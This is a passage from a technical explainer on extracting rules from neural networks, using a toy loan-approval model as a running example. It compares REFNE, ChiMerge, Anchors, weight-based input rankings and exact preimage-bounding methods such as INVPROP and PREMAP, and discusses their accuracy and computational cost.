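Random queries would probably find such a case. If incomes and debts run from 0 to 100 and ages from 18 to 80, about 16% of whole-number applicants meet the false rule's conditions but are rejected by the model. Doubling the data adds eight applicants, and the chance that none of them is such a case is about 24%. With a thousand added applicants, that chance would be practically zero. A fidelity threshold of 50% would also remove the rule if REFNE measured fidelity on random applicants, because the model approves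 only 31% of the applicants the rule covers.

Removing the false rule doesn't bring back the true one. Once the query is in the data, A and C also lose their rule, and only E, G and H still have one. Even among people with high incomes, the interval "debt up to 65" contains both approvals and rejections, so no combination of these intervals can describe an approval, and adding more queries cannot help until the debt cut moves.

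A needless cut can lead to a false rule even when the other cuts are right. With income cut at 50, debt at 40 and age at 40, the pair "debt up to 40 and age up to 40" again contains only A and C. If the search tries this pair before it tries income with debt, it produces another false rule about age. REFNE picks inputs at random, so two runs on the same data could give different rulesets.

### Choosing the cuts

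The original REFNE uses an algorithm named ChiMerge to make the cuts. ChiMerge starts with a separate interval for each value of an input and repeatedly merges neighbouring intervals whose cases have similar classes. To measure similarity, it uses the chi-squared statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2} \sum_{j} \frac{(n_{ij} - e_{ij})^2}{e_{ij}}, \qquad e_{ij} = \frac{r_i\, c_j}{n}.$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of cases in interval *i* that belong to class *j*, $r_i$ is the number of cases in interval *i*, $c_j$ is the number in class *j* across both intervals, and *n* is the total. $e_{ij}$ is the count expected if the interval made no difference to the class. ChiMerge merges the pair of intervals with the lowest $\chi^2$ and repeats this until every remaining pair has a $\chi^2$ above a threshold. For two classes, the threshold is 3.84 at the usual 5% significance level.

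On the eight applicants, ChiMerge leaves debt with two intervals, 10 to 35 and 60 to 80, whose $\chi^2$ is 4.8. Age merges into a single interval and so correctly drops out of the search, but income also merges into one. The last step merges incomes of 20 to 30 (two rejections) with incomes of 55 to 90 (four approvals and two rejections) because their $\chi^2$ is only 2.67. REFNE can then write a rule only for high debts, and its coverage is 3/8.

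Changing ChiMerge's threshold doesn't solve this. A threshold below 3 splits income into five intervals, and one above 3 leaves a single interval. The problem is that ChiMerge processes one input at a time. E and F have high incomes but large debts, so their rejections look like noise when income is considered alone. With all 10,201 combinations of income and debt, the pattern is clear enough despite these rejections that ChiMerge puts both cuts exactly at the model's thresholds.

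Discretisation can select inputs before the search for combinations begins, and it can discard one that the model relies on. Three years before REFNE, Zhou, Chen and Chen (2000) tried to reduce this risk in *A statistics based approach for extracting priority rules from trained neural networks*. Their extractor, STARE, can cut each input into a different number of intervals and avoids unnecessary cuts.

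### Anchors: a rule for one answer

REFNE rejects a combination if a single case contradicts it, so the test gets harder to pass as the data grow. A rule that is correct for 99% of the cases it covers has a 37% chance of passing 100 random cases, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 1,000. More queries therefore remove rules that most readers would find useful, along with false ones.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) allow rules to have some exceptions. They start from one case *x* and look for conditions, all true of *x*, that almost guarantee the model's answer. They call such a set of conditions an anchor. In one of their examples, a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the anchor for the sentence "This movie is not bad" is the presence of the words "not" and "bad".

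To test a candidate *A*, the method needs a distribution *D* of altered versions of the case, and a restricted distribution $D(\cdot \mid A)$ in which the conditions in *A* hold. Two quantities describe the candidate:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[M(z) = M(x)\big], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[A \text{ holds for } z\big].$$

Precision is the probability that the model's answer stays the same while the conditions hold. Coverage here is the probability that the conditions hold. The method looks for the anchor with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least $\tau$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and $\delta$ to 0.05.

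For tables of data, they draw a row from a validation set and force the conditions in *A* to hold, leaving the rest of the row as it was. Take applicant A, whom the loan model approves, with cuts at income 50, debt 40 and age 40, and use the eight applicants as the rows:

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 8/8 |
| Age at most 40 | 50% | 4/8 |
| Income at least 50 | 62.5% | 6/8 |
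| Debt at most 40 | 75% | 5/8 |
| Debt at most 40, age at most 40 | 75% | 2/8 |
| Debt at most 40, income at least 50 | 100% | 4/8 |

The simplest version of the search repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest precision. It picks debt first and income second, then stops because precision has passed 95%. This time the false rule about age fails, because when the method draws G's row and changes the age to 40 or less, the income is still 30 and the model still rejects the applicant. Recombining real rows produces queries like this one, which the eight applicants alone could not supply.

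#### Sampling and the beam search

With realistic data, the method can't compute precision exactly, so it queries the model to estimate it. Testing every candidate equally would waste queries, since most are clearly poor. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machine in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and each pull is one query that shows whether the model's answer stays the same.

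The algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the precision of each candidate. At every step it samples two candidates: the one with the highest average precision so far and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the first candidate's precision is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's. Ribeiro and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.1, which is fairly loose, but it affects only which candidates survive. A separate check draws more samples until it establishes with high confidence whether the chosen rule's precision is above or below 95%.

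Ribeiro and colleagues use a beam search because a search that keeps only one candidate can't undo a bad early choice and favours short rules regardless of their coverage. The beam search keeps the ten best candidates at each length and returns the anchor with the highest coverage. Adding a condition can never raise coverage, so the search drops any candidate that covers no more than the best anchor so far.

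A feature-selection extractor returns one set of conditions that is enough to produce the model's output, even when other sets would also be enough. For example, the model rejects applicant H for two independent reasons, an income below 50 and a debt above 40. The search returns the debt rule because it covers three applicants, while the income rule covers two. Someone who read only the debt rule might tell H to pay off the debt, but the model would still reject H because of the low income.

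#### Long anchors and bad intervals

Cases near a decision boundary need many conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whose salary a model predicts is above $50,000 with a probability of only 57%. His anchor has nine conditions, including his country, race, age group and occupation. The rule is accurate, but a reader learns little from it except that the case is close to the boundary.

Continuous inputs must be cut into intervals, which again causes problems. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists lost detail and arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the search can always fall back on a rule that matches the case exactly, but this doesn't help if the rule can only use intervals. With the debt cut at 65, a rule that uses all three conditions describing applicant A still allows debts such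 as F's 60. Six applicants have debts up to 65, and five of those debts are within the model's limit. If the method samples debts from these six people, precision can't exceed 83%, and no anchor for A exists.

Precision also depends on *D*. Combining one person's income with another's debt can produce unlikely applicants, much as setting an input to 0 does in RxREN. For images, the method keeps the parts in the anchor and covers the rest with another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues describe some of the results as bizarre.

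#### From single answers to the whole model

An anchor explains only one answer, so Ribeiro and colleagues select a fixed number of anchors that together cover as many validation cases as possible. They add anchors one at a time, each time choosing the one that covers the most new cases. On the loan data with the good cuts, three anchors are enough: those for A (high income and low debt), H (high debt) and G (low income). REFNE found the same three rules.

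For a more complex model, a small selection of anchors leaves many cases unexplained, and the anchors may conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues consider conflicts unlikely, and a bound on the overlap between anchors supports this. Wherever two anchors with different answers overlap, at least one is wrong. If both have a precision of at least 95%, their overlap can be at most 5% of the sum of their coverages. Two anchors that each cover 20% of cases would therefore overlap on at most 2% of all cases.

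El Mekkaoui and colleagues list Anchors among the methods that explain a whole network, but the original paper presents each anchor as a local explanation. The definition of precision supports the local reading, since it compares every answer with the model's answer for *x*. Only the selection step turns anchors into an account of the whole model, though a partial one.

### Ranking the inputs first

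Feature-selection extractors first score the inputs and keep those with the highest scores. A rule learner then combines these inputs into rules. Having fewer inputs makes the rules much easier to learn, but the learner can't use an input discarded in the first step.

Baba, Enbutu and Yoda proposed one of the oldest scores, the causal index, in 1990. It follows every path from an input to an output, multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. For a network with one hidden layer, the index for input *i* and output *j* is

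$$CI_{ij} = \sum_{h} w_{ih}\, v_{hj},$$

where $w_{ih}$ is the weight from the input to hidden unit *h*, and $v_{hj}$ is the weight from that unit to the output. A positive index means that the output tends to rise with the input, and a larger absolute value means a stronger relationship.

The causal index ignores the nonlinear function inside each unit, so it can be badly wrong. For example, suppose a network has one input *x* and two hidden units. One unit outputs *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for −*x*. The network adds the two outputs, so its answer is the distance of *x* from 0. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1, and both weights out are 1. The causal index is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, even though the answer depends only on *x*. The index for age could be 0 for the same reason in a lender's model that rejects both unusually young and unusually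 old applicants.

Several later methods also use the weights. DEDEC analyses them to rank the inputs for a rule extractor. GLARE ranks the inputs separately for each class by the size of the weights. BRAINNE uses the weights to choose the inputs that go into its rules, but its early versions could not be applied to every trained network, because they required a particular training method and, for networks with a hidden layer, a special architecture.

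Goh's 1993 sensitivity index needs only queries to the model. It measures how strongly the output responds to an input across that input's range, and it peaks at critical values. For a loan applicant with a small debt, the index for income would peak at 50. For an applicant with a debt of 80, it would have no peak, because the model rejects them at any income. An extractor could therefore use the peaks to choose where to cut as well as which inputs to keep.

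Some methods turn the scores directly into rules such as "if income is large, then approval is likely". These rules give the direction of an effect but no threshold, so someone must define "large" before calculating the rules' fidelity.

#### What the rule learner adds

El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify FERNN as a hybrid that describes each hidden unit by a weighted sum of inputs and uses a decision tree to link the hidden units to the classes. *Opening the Neural Network Blackbox*, by Setiono, Leow and Thong, describes a related method, REFANN, for networks that predict a number. REFANN removes any input or hidden unit the network does not need, approximates each remaining hidden unit by straight lines, and writes one linear formula for each resulting region.

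In one example, a network predicts the performance of computer processors from six inputs. Pruning removes seven of its eight hidden units and two of the inputs, the cycle time and the minimum number of channels. The remaining hidden unit divides the processors into two regions by a weighted sum of the other four inputs. A condition on a weighted sum is hard to read, so REFANN uses C4.5 to replace it with simpler conditions, such as "maximum memory at most 24,000 and cache at most 142" for the first region.

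The simpler conditions did not change the error on the test data, but that set contained only 21 computers, and the two versions can disagree on others. For example, the weighted sum places a computer with a minimum memory of 2,000, a maximum memory of 24,000, a cache of 142 and up to 20 channels in the second region, while C4.5's rule places it in the first.

A rule learner can also handle the loan model without cuts chosen in advance. RxREN's removal counts rank income first, debt second and age last. Suppose an extractor keeps income and debt and grows a decision tree on the eight applicants, placing each cut midway between neighbouring values. The tree splits on debt at 47.5, then splits the five applicants with smaller debts on income at 42.5. The resulting rule is "approve if income is at least 42.5 and debt is at most 47.5, otherwise reject".

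This rule agrees with the model on 93% of the 10,201 combinations of income and debt, compared with 77% for the ranges RxREN derived from the same eight people. The tree also avoids ChiMerge's mistake because it searches for an income cut only among applicants with small debts, where G is the only one rejected and the pattern is obvious.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify all the attribution methods they reviewed as explaining the whole model, but add that newer scores, such as those from LIME and SHAP, mostly explain single answers. To rank inputs by these scores, an extractor must first combine them over many cases, which can place an input that matters only to a small group near the bottom. Whether the rules describe the whole model depends just as much on the rule learner's data. A learner trained on cases from the whole input space produces rules that describe the whole model, while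 one trained only on altered versions of one applicant produces rules that describe the model's behaviour around that person.

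## What each strategy costs to run

A query-only extractor runs the model to get answers and searches through the answers it has stored. Most of RxREN's computation goes to queries, while most of REFNE's goes to searching. Which one needs less computation therefore depends on how much each query takes and on the number of inputs.

### Counting the operations

Take a model with *l* inputs and a dataset of *N* cases. RxREN sets each input to 0 in every case, so one round takes *lN* queries, plus *N* for the unchanged cases. If it removes inputs one at a time and recounts the remaining ones after every removal, the total can reach

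$$N\,\big[\,l + (l-1) + \dots + 1\,\big] = \frac{l(l+1)}{2}\,N.$$

REFNE queries the model once for each training case and once for each invented case, or about 2*N* times, regardless of the number of inputs. A single RxREN round therefore takes *l*/2 times as many queries as REFNE needs in total.

REFNE's main cost comes afterwards. If every input has *v* possible values or intervals, the number of candidate rules with up to three conditions is

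$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} \binom{l}{k}\, v^k,$$

where $\binom{l}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* inputs and $v^k$ is the number of ways to combine their values.

The datasets that Vilone and Longo used give an idea of realistic sizes. One describes forest cover with 54 inputs, and another describes the handwriting in a medieval Bible with 10. The table shows the worst case for both sizes, with 10,000 cases and five values per input:

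| | 10 inputs | 54 inputs | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxREN queries, one round | 100,000 | 540,000 | 5.4 times |
| RxREN queries, recounting after every removal | 550,000 | 14,850,000 | 27 times |
| REFNE queries | 20,000 | 20,000 | none |
| REFNE candidate rules | 16,175 | 3,136,545 | 194 times |

Real runs usually need fewer queries because RxREN stops as soon as a removal lowers accuracy too much. If it removes 20 of the 54 inputs one by one and fails on the next, it makes 9.24 million queries. If those 20 inputs all have the same lowest count, the version that removes tied inputs together needs two rounds and 880,000 queries. An implementation could also count the changed answers once and then only re-measure accuracy after each removal, which takes at most about 1.08 million queries.

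REFNE stops when every case has a rule. On the loan model, with income and debt each split into two ranges, it found its three rules after testing five of the eight candidates. It picks inputs at random, so the length of the search can vary with the order. The search is longest when some cases never get a rule, because REFNE then tests every candidate.

The number of values also varies between inputs. In the forest data, 44 of the 54 inputs are categorical. If each of those has only two values, the number of candidates falls from 3.1 million to about 419,000.

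#### When queries are expensive

For a small network on the user's own computer, the two strategies take about the same amount of computation. A network with 54 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units, like those of the loan network, has 1,136 weights, so one RxREN round takes about 613 million multiplications. REFNE can test all the value combinations for a given set of inputs in one pass through its 20,000 stored cases. There are 26,289 sets of up to three inputs, so testing them all takes about 526 million case look-ups. An ordinary computer should finish either task in seconds or minutes.

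The number of queries matters more if the model is slow or runs on someone else's server. If each query takes a tenth of a second and queries run one at a time, REFNE's 20,000 queries take 33 minutes, one RxREN round takes 15 hours, and RxREN's worst case takes 17 days. Zhou and colleagues designed REFNE for ensembles, where each query means running several networks, so its small number of queries suits that use.

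RxREN can make fewer queries by using fewer cases. With 1,000 cases, a round takes 90 minutes instead of 15 hours, but the ranges in the rules then depend on fewer people. Another advantage of REFNE is that it can reuse its stored answers. If the first cuts work badly, as the debt cut at 65 did in the loan example, it can make new cuts and search again without another query.

RE-Re-RX and ERENNR don't fit this comparison because they retrain networks during extraction, and counting queries leaves out the cost of training.

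#### When there are many inputs

REFNE scales worst with the number of inputs. Doubling the inputs roughly doubles the queries in one RxREN round but multiplies REFNE's candidates by about eight. With 200 inputs, REFNE has 165 million candidates. Its developers chose the limit of three conditions for readability, but the limit also keeps the search manageable, because allowing a fourth condition with 54 inputs would raise the number of candidates from 3 million to 201 million.

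El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe this limit as one of the usual ways to shorten a search. Another is to consider only combinations that occur in the data. With 20,000 stored cases, no set of inputs can produce more than 20,000 candidates, however finely the extractor divides their values. Large problems require some shortcut of this kind. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* describes producing rules from multilayer networks as NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only moderately with its size.

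Testing many candidates also makes false rules more likely. Suppose a million candidates cover ten cases each, and their conditions are unrelated to the model's answers, which are split evenly between two classes. About 2,000 of those candidates would pass REFNE's test by chance. More invented cases would remove many of them, but each new case requires another query.

Cutting the inputs into intervals takes time too. If all 20,000 cases have different incomes, ChiMerge starts with 20,000 intervals, and a simple implementation that recalculates every comparison after each merge does about 200 million calculations for that input alone. A better implementation would recalculate only the comparisons between the merged interval and its neighbours. Vilone and Longo replaced ChiMerge with a method that needed less computing, and they capped the size of TREPAN's trees to save time.

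### Published run times

There appears to be no published comparison of the two strategies' run times. The available figures are for other extractors, and they mostly show how badly some methods scale.

Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, timed EC-DT, which reads a network's weights and converts the whole network into an equivalent decision tree. They used HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset so large that such datasets can hold millions of cases, and varied the number of hidden units:

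| Hidden units | Time for EC-DT |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.94 seconds |
| 20 | 34 minutes |
| 30 | 24 days |

Each extra hidden unit roughly doubles EC-DT's running time, so ten extra units multiply it by about 1,000 (2<sup>10</sup>). RxREN and REFNE avoid this growth because an extra hidden unit only makes each query slightly slower, but unlike EC-DT, they don't guarantee an exact match.

Nguyen and colleagues also timed C5, a successor to C4.5. C5 was much faster than EC-DT on datasets with fewer than 21,000 cases, but slower on the largest ones, including HIGGS. C5's running time depends on the number of cases and inputs, while EC-DT's barely changes with the number of cases. C4.5Rule-PANE probably scales similarly to C5, since it runs C5's predecessor.

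Other recent figures come from ensembles of decision trees, where extractors can read rules directly from the trees. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) reports that exact extraction from XGBoost, a widely used program for building such ensembles, took several hours on some data. Training the model on the Amazon dataset took only about 45 minutes, but extracting its rules needed up to 400 GB of memory. Most of the other experiments needed 32 GB. The experiments ran on a cluster with AMD EPYC processors.

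In *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* (2026), two rule extractors, FIRE and TreeExtract, timed out so often on some datasets that a full comparison was impossible. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods on data with up to 577,601 cases and 440 inputs, but it also lacks some results for several methods, partly because of limits on run time. A table of results can therefore make a slow extractor look better than it is if it leaves out the datasets on which the extractor never finished.

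### Images and text

Images have far more inputs than the tables considered so far. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of test images, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With 10,000 images, one RxREN round takes 7.84 million queries. With five levels of brightness per pixel, REFNE has about 10 billion candidates. For text, if each of 10,000 words is an input marked present or absent, REFNE has over a trillion candidates.

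Faster computers would not make the rules useful, because a single pixel means very little. Setting one pixel to 0 rarely changes a network's output, since the neighbouring pixels contain nearly the same information. RxREN's counts would be close to 0 for almost every pixel, as they were for income and savings when either could substitute for the other. REFNE would rarely find three pixels that determine the digit. A reader would learn almost nothing from even a correct rule such as "if pixel 312 is bright and pixel 340 is dark, then 7", and the rule could fail if someone wrote the same 7 slightly further left.

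A word means more on its own than a pixel does, but its effect depends on the words around it, as in "not bad". Modern language models also convert each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, and a range for one of those numbers means nothing to a reader.

One way to reduce the search is to explain a single answer. Anchors considers only conditions that are true of the case being explained, so a review containing 20 different words has 1,350 sets of up to three words. The resulting rule applies only to that review and others like it.

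#### Grouping inputs

Another remedy is to group the inputs, as Anchors does with the parts of an image. If an extractor divides an MNIST digit into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and either shows or hides each block, it has 49 inputs instead of 784. One RxREN round then takes 490,000 queries, and REFNE has 152,194 candidates instead of 10 billion. Grouping removes most of the computation but only partly solves the problem of meaning. A reader can look at a block, but the same block may contain the top of one person's 7 and the middle of another's. Hiding a block also creates an unnatural image.

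#### Named concepts

Researchers have recently tried to connect rules to concepts that people can name, such as "contains a circle". Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) tested one such method in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. The method takes images labelled by whether they contain a concept and records how strongly the network's hidden units respond to each image. It then grows a decision tree that predicts the concept from those responses. Each branch that ends in images that all contain the concept, or all lack it, becomes a rule.

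They tested the method on MNIST and on microscope images of lymphoma, and reported the best single rule for each concept. A rule's precision is the share of images meeting its conditions that show the concept. Its recall is the share of images showing the concept that meet its conditions.

| Images | Average precision | Average recall | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
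| Lymphoma | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

The rules are almost always right when they apply, but they miss many images. For "circle", which covers the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9, the best rule matched only 30% of those images. Using several rules for each concept would raise recall but produce even more conditions to read.

These rules also solve only part of the original problem. Each rule concludes with a concept, but its conditions are still about hidden units, which mean no more to a reader than pixels do. Explaining the network's decisions would require a second set of rules that leads from concepts to answers. The MNIST concepts are a weak test of this because each one is a digit or a group of digits. "Circle" is a list of four classes, so one cannot tell from the labels whether the network recognises circles separately from the digits that contain them.

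If the inputs were concepts, the search would take little computation. With 14 concepts that are either present or absent, REFNE would have only 3,304 candidates. Much of the work would shift to the people who label the images, and their choice of concepts would limit what the rules could express. Feature selection seems easier to adapt to concepts than reverse engineering, because it can search images that people have already labelled. RxREN would have to remove concepts such as "contains a circle" from each image, which is not as simple as setting an input to 0. REFNE invents cases, so someone would have to produce new images with the required concepts.

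Many researchers now build symbols into the model instead of extracting them afterwards. Of the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, 123 combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning in one system, while 79 extract symbolic knowledge from trained networks. Work on combined systems has grown quickly since 2020, while work on extraction has levelled off. Building symbols in can also save computing time. In *What Comes Next and Why*, a model with built-in rules took 15 to 20 minutes to train on artificial data, and extracting its rules took almost no extra time. But this approach is an option only for someone who can choose the model, and it does not help to explain a network already in use.

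## Exact versions of both strategies

An extractor that only queries a model cannot rule out exceptions among inputs it hasn't tried. To prove a rule, it must account for every input the rule covers, and it cannot test them all individually when the inputs are continuous. Exact methods therefore use the network's weights to calculate its output across a whole region of inputs at once.

### Pushing intervals through a network

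A network with two hidden units can compute the loan model exactly:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 50 - \text{income}), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ \text{debt} - 40), \qquad p = h_1 + h_2.$$

The unit $h_1$ measures how far income falls short of 50, and $h_2$ measures how far debt exceeds 40. The network approves when the penalty *p* is 0 or less and rejects otherwise. The function $\max(0, z)$, known as ReLU, is the most common nonlinear function in current networks.

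Thrun's validity interval analysis starts from the ranges in a rule and works out the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. With incomes and debts from 0 to 100, three candidate rules give these intervals:

| Rule | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 55 to 80 and debt 10 to 35, approve | 0 | 0 | 0 | always true |
| Income 55 to 80, approve | 0 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 | undecided |
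| Income 20 to 30, approve | 20 to 30 | 0 to 60 | 20 to 90 | always false |

The calculation for the top row takes about as much arithmetic as two ordinary runs of the network, but it covers all 676 whole-number combinations in the ranges and all the fractional values between them.

A backward pass can provide more information about the undecided rule. Suppose the network rejects someone with an income of 55 to 80. The penalty must then be above 0, and since $h_1$ is 0, $h_2$ must be above 0, so the debt must be above 40. This narrows the interval for debt from the whole scale to the rule's exceptions. For the top row, the same assumption leads to a contradiction, because both units are 0 and the penalty cannot be positive. No applicant there can be rejected, which proves the rule. Lal and Mithal (2022) explain in *NN2Rules* that Thrun's method carries out these steps by linear programming,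 which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The method repeats the passes through the layers in both directions, and when no values are left, the combination of intervals it is testing is impossible.

The intervals can be much too wide, because the method keeps one for each unit and does not track how the units depend on each other. If the loan network had two more hidden units, each equal to the applicant's age, and the penalty added one and subtracted the other, the network's decisions would stay the same. But for ages from 18 to 80, the interval for the difference between the two units would run from −62 to 62, so the top rule in the table would become undecided too. Splitting age into four ranges of at most 16 years would be enough to show again that the bottom rule is false, because its penalty is at least 20. The top rule would need a separate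 check for each age, because its penalty is exactly 0, which leaves no margin for a wider interval.

Every extra input of this kind multiplies the number of pieces. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 proof that verifying a neural network exactly is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Linear programs are slow even when they give only approximate bounds. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) lists average times of 13 minutes to two and a half hours for DeepSRGR, a recent verifier that uses linear programs and a condition on the output to tighten intervals, on digit classifiers with up to nine layers of 200 units. The paper's own method took one to nine seconds on average, but the DeepSRGR times come from an earlier paper and probably from different computers.

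### Following the boundary

HYPINV, which Saad and Wunsch published in 2007, looks for the boundary between two classes. It starts from a training case and follows the gradient, the direction in which the network's output changes fastest, until it reaches a point where the predicted class changes. The boundary point and the gradient there define a flat surface, which HYPINV writes as a condition on a weighted sum of inputs.

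For applicant G, with an income of 30 and a debt of 20, only income affects the penalty. HYPINV would raise the income to 50 and find the boundary "income is 50". For F, with an income of 65 and a debt of 60, it would lower the debt to 40. HYPINV does even better on the model that approves anyone whose income is at least as large as their debt. Starting from an income of 70 and a debt of 30, it lowers the income and raises the debt by 20 each, reaching 50 and 50. It then recovers the whole diagonal boundary, which a single range per input cannot describe.

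But if the boundary is curved, the flat surface is accurate only near the point where the two touch. HYPINV finds real boundary points but does not prove that the rules hold between them. Kotha and colleagues also call this kind of inversion "prohibitively slow".

### Inner and outer bounds on a preimage

The preimage of "approve" is the set of all applicants whom the model approves. In general, for a set of possible inputs *X* and a class *k*, an inner bound *I* and an outer bound *O* satisfy

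$$I \;\subseteq\; \{x \in X : M(x) = k\} \;\subseteq\; O.$$

Every point in an inner bound gets the stated class. An outer bound contains every point that gets the class, but may contain others.

The loan model approves 2,091 of the 10,201 combinations of income and debt. The box "income 55 to 80, debt 10 to 35" is an inner bound and covers 32% of the approved combinations. The box "income at least 40, debt at most 60" is an outer bound and contains 3,721 combinations, 1.8 times as many as the model approves. The inner bound justifies the rule "if inside, approve". The outer bound justifies "if outside, reject", but not "if inside, approve", because it includes people with an income of 45 whom the model rejects. Neither valid rule covers the 3,045 combinations between the two bounds. RxREN's observed range, "income 55 to 80", is neither kind of bound, because it includes some people the model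 rejects and leaves out some it approves.

#### Straight lines in place of bends

Current methods get their bounds by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If the value *z* entering a unit lies between a negative limit *l* and a positive limit *u*, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1}.$$

Take incomes from 40 to 60 and debts from 30 to 50. The values entering both units of the loan network then lie between −10 and 10, and adding the two upper lines gives

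$$p \;\le\; 15 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{income} - \text{debt}).$$

The right-hand side is 0 or less only when income exceeds debt by at least 30. In this region, that happens only at the corner where income is 60 and debt is 30, so the inner bound is a single point. For the outer bound, setting $\alpha$ to 1 for income and 0 for debt gives $p \ge 50 - \text{income}$. Approval therefore requires an income of at least 50, so the outer bound covers half the region, while the model approves a quarter of it.

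Splitting the region at income 50 and at debt 40 makes the straight lines match the ReLUs exactly, because neither unit switches between off and on within a piece. A network with *n* hidden units can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> such pieces, one for each combination of units on and off. For two layers of 16 units, that is about 4.3 billion, although many of these combinations may never occur.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) describes computing an exact preimage as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Counting solutions is thought to be harder than deciding whether one exists. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) gives #P-hardness as its reason for using approximate preimages to train networks that certify safety.

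#### INVPROP and PREMAP

INVPROP, the method of Kotha and colleagues, computes outer bounds on the preimage. It picks a direction and finds a lower limit on how far the preimage extends that way, using the condition on the output to tighten the intervals in every layer. For the loan model's approvals, the lowest income is 50 and the highest debt is 40, so the smallest box around them is also the exact preimage. Rejections are harder to bound because they form an L shape, and the smallest box around it is the whole square, which rules out no applicants. Splitting the square at income 50 solves this, because everyone with an income below 50 is rejected and everyone rejected with an income of 50 or above has a debt above 40.

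The same thing happened in one of their experiments, on a network with two inputs and about 400 units that separates familiar data from outliers. Without splitting, the outer bound was 4.4 times the size of the preimage. With four pieces, it was 1.14 times the size, and the computation took 12 seconds. An exact solver took 26 minutes to produce a single unsplit region 1.47 times the size of the preimage. Kotha and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an image could alter the answer of an object detector with 167,000 neurons, but they did not compute a preimage for it.

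Zhang and colleagues compute both kinds of bound with their program PREMAP. It repeatedly splits the region, each time choosing the piece where the bound is furthest from the estimated preimage. The bound is valid whenever the user stops. One test uses a network with two hidden layers of 10 units that assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots, each a quarter of a square. The exact method took over 50 minutes per lot. PREMAP took about a second for each bound, with inner bounds that covered 92% to 96% of the preimage and outer bounds that were 6% to 10% too large. One square is enough to describe each lot, but the exact preimages needed 7 to 20 pieces because the network had learned slightly crooked borders. The pieces can also have sloping sides, which become conditions on weighted sums.

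*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, which chooses splits better than PREMAP and extends the method from fully connected networks to convolutional ones, which are designed for images. On a controller that balances a pole on a cart, PREMAP2 covered 78% of the preimage in 21 seconds, while PREMAP covered 27% in ten minutes. This comparison probably understates PREMAP's performance, because both programs had to split on hidden units, and splitting on inputs may suit small control tasks better. When Marzari and colleagues ran PREMAP on what appears to be the same task, it covered 75.5% in 32 seconds.

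The results on images are more impressive. Björklund and colleagues let the pixels in a small patch of a traffic-sign photograph take any colour and kept the rest of the photograph fixed. On a convolutional network with 28,800 activations in its first layer alone, PREMAP2 reached its target of 90% coverage within ten minutes in 70% of cases. PREMAP, which they adapted to convolutional networks for the comparison, reached it in 36%. The largest patches were 6 × 6 pixels, so at most 108 of the photograph's 3,072 colour values could vary. Each bound therefore applies only to changes within a small patch of one photograph and reveals little about how the network recognises signs in general.

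PREMAP2 can still show which parts of an image matter. Hiding part of an image usually means choosing a replacement, such as grey, which causes the same problem as RxREN's zeros. PREMAP2 instead considers every possible replacement and estimates the share that change the answer. On images made of one traffic sign and three unrelated pictures, all the patches it highlighted lay on the sign. In about a fifth of the explanations, though, no single patch could change the answer, so there was nothing to highlight.

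#### Coverage of people and coverage of space

The proofs apply to the points inside an inner bound. PREMAP and PREMAP2 estimate the bound's coverage by sampling, because calculating the preimage's exact size would be as hard as the original problem. Björklund and colleagues found that with 2,000 samples, the uncertainty in the estimate was below one percentage point on most tasks.

A rule can cover most of the input space but few real cases. The box "income 55 to 100, debt 0 to 40" is an inner bound that contains 90% of the approved combinations, but it leaves out everyone with an income from 50 to 54. If most of a lender's customers earn that much, the rule applies to few of them, even though it is proved. PREMAP2 lets the user weight inputs by how common they are, but the weights make the estimates less precise. In a test of fairness between men and women, 100 weighted samples gave only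 about as much precision as 4 to 7 unweighted ones.

#### Proof for most of a box

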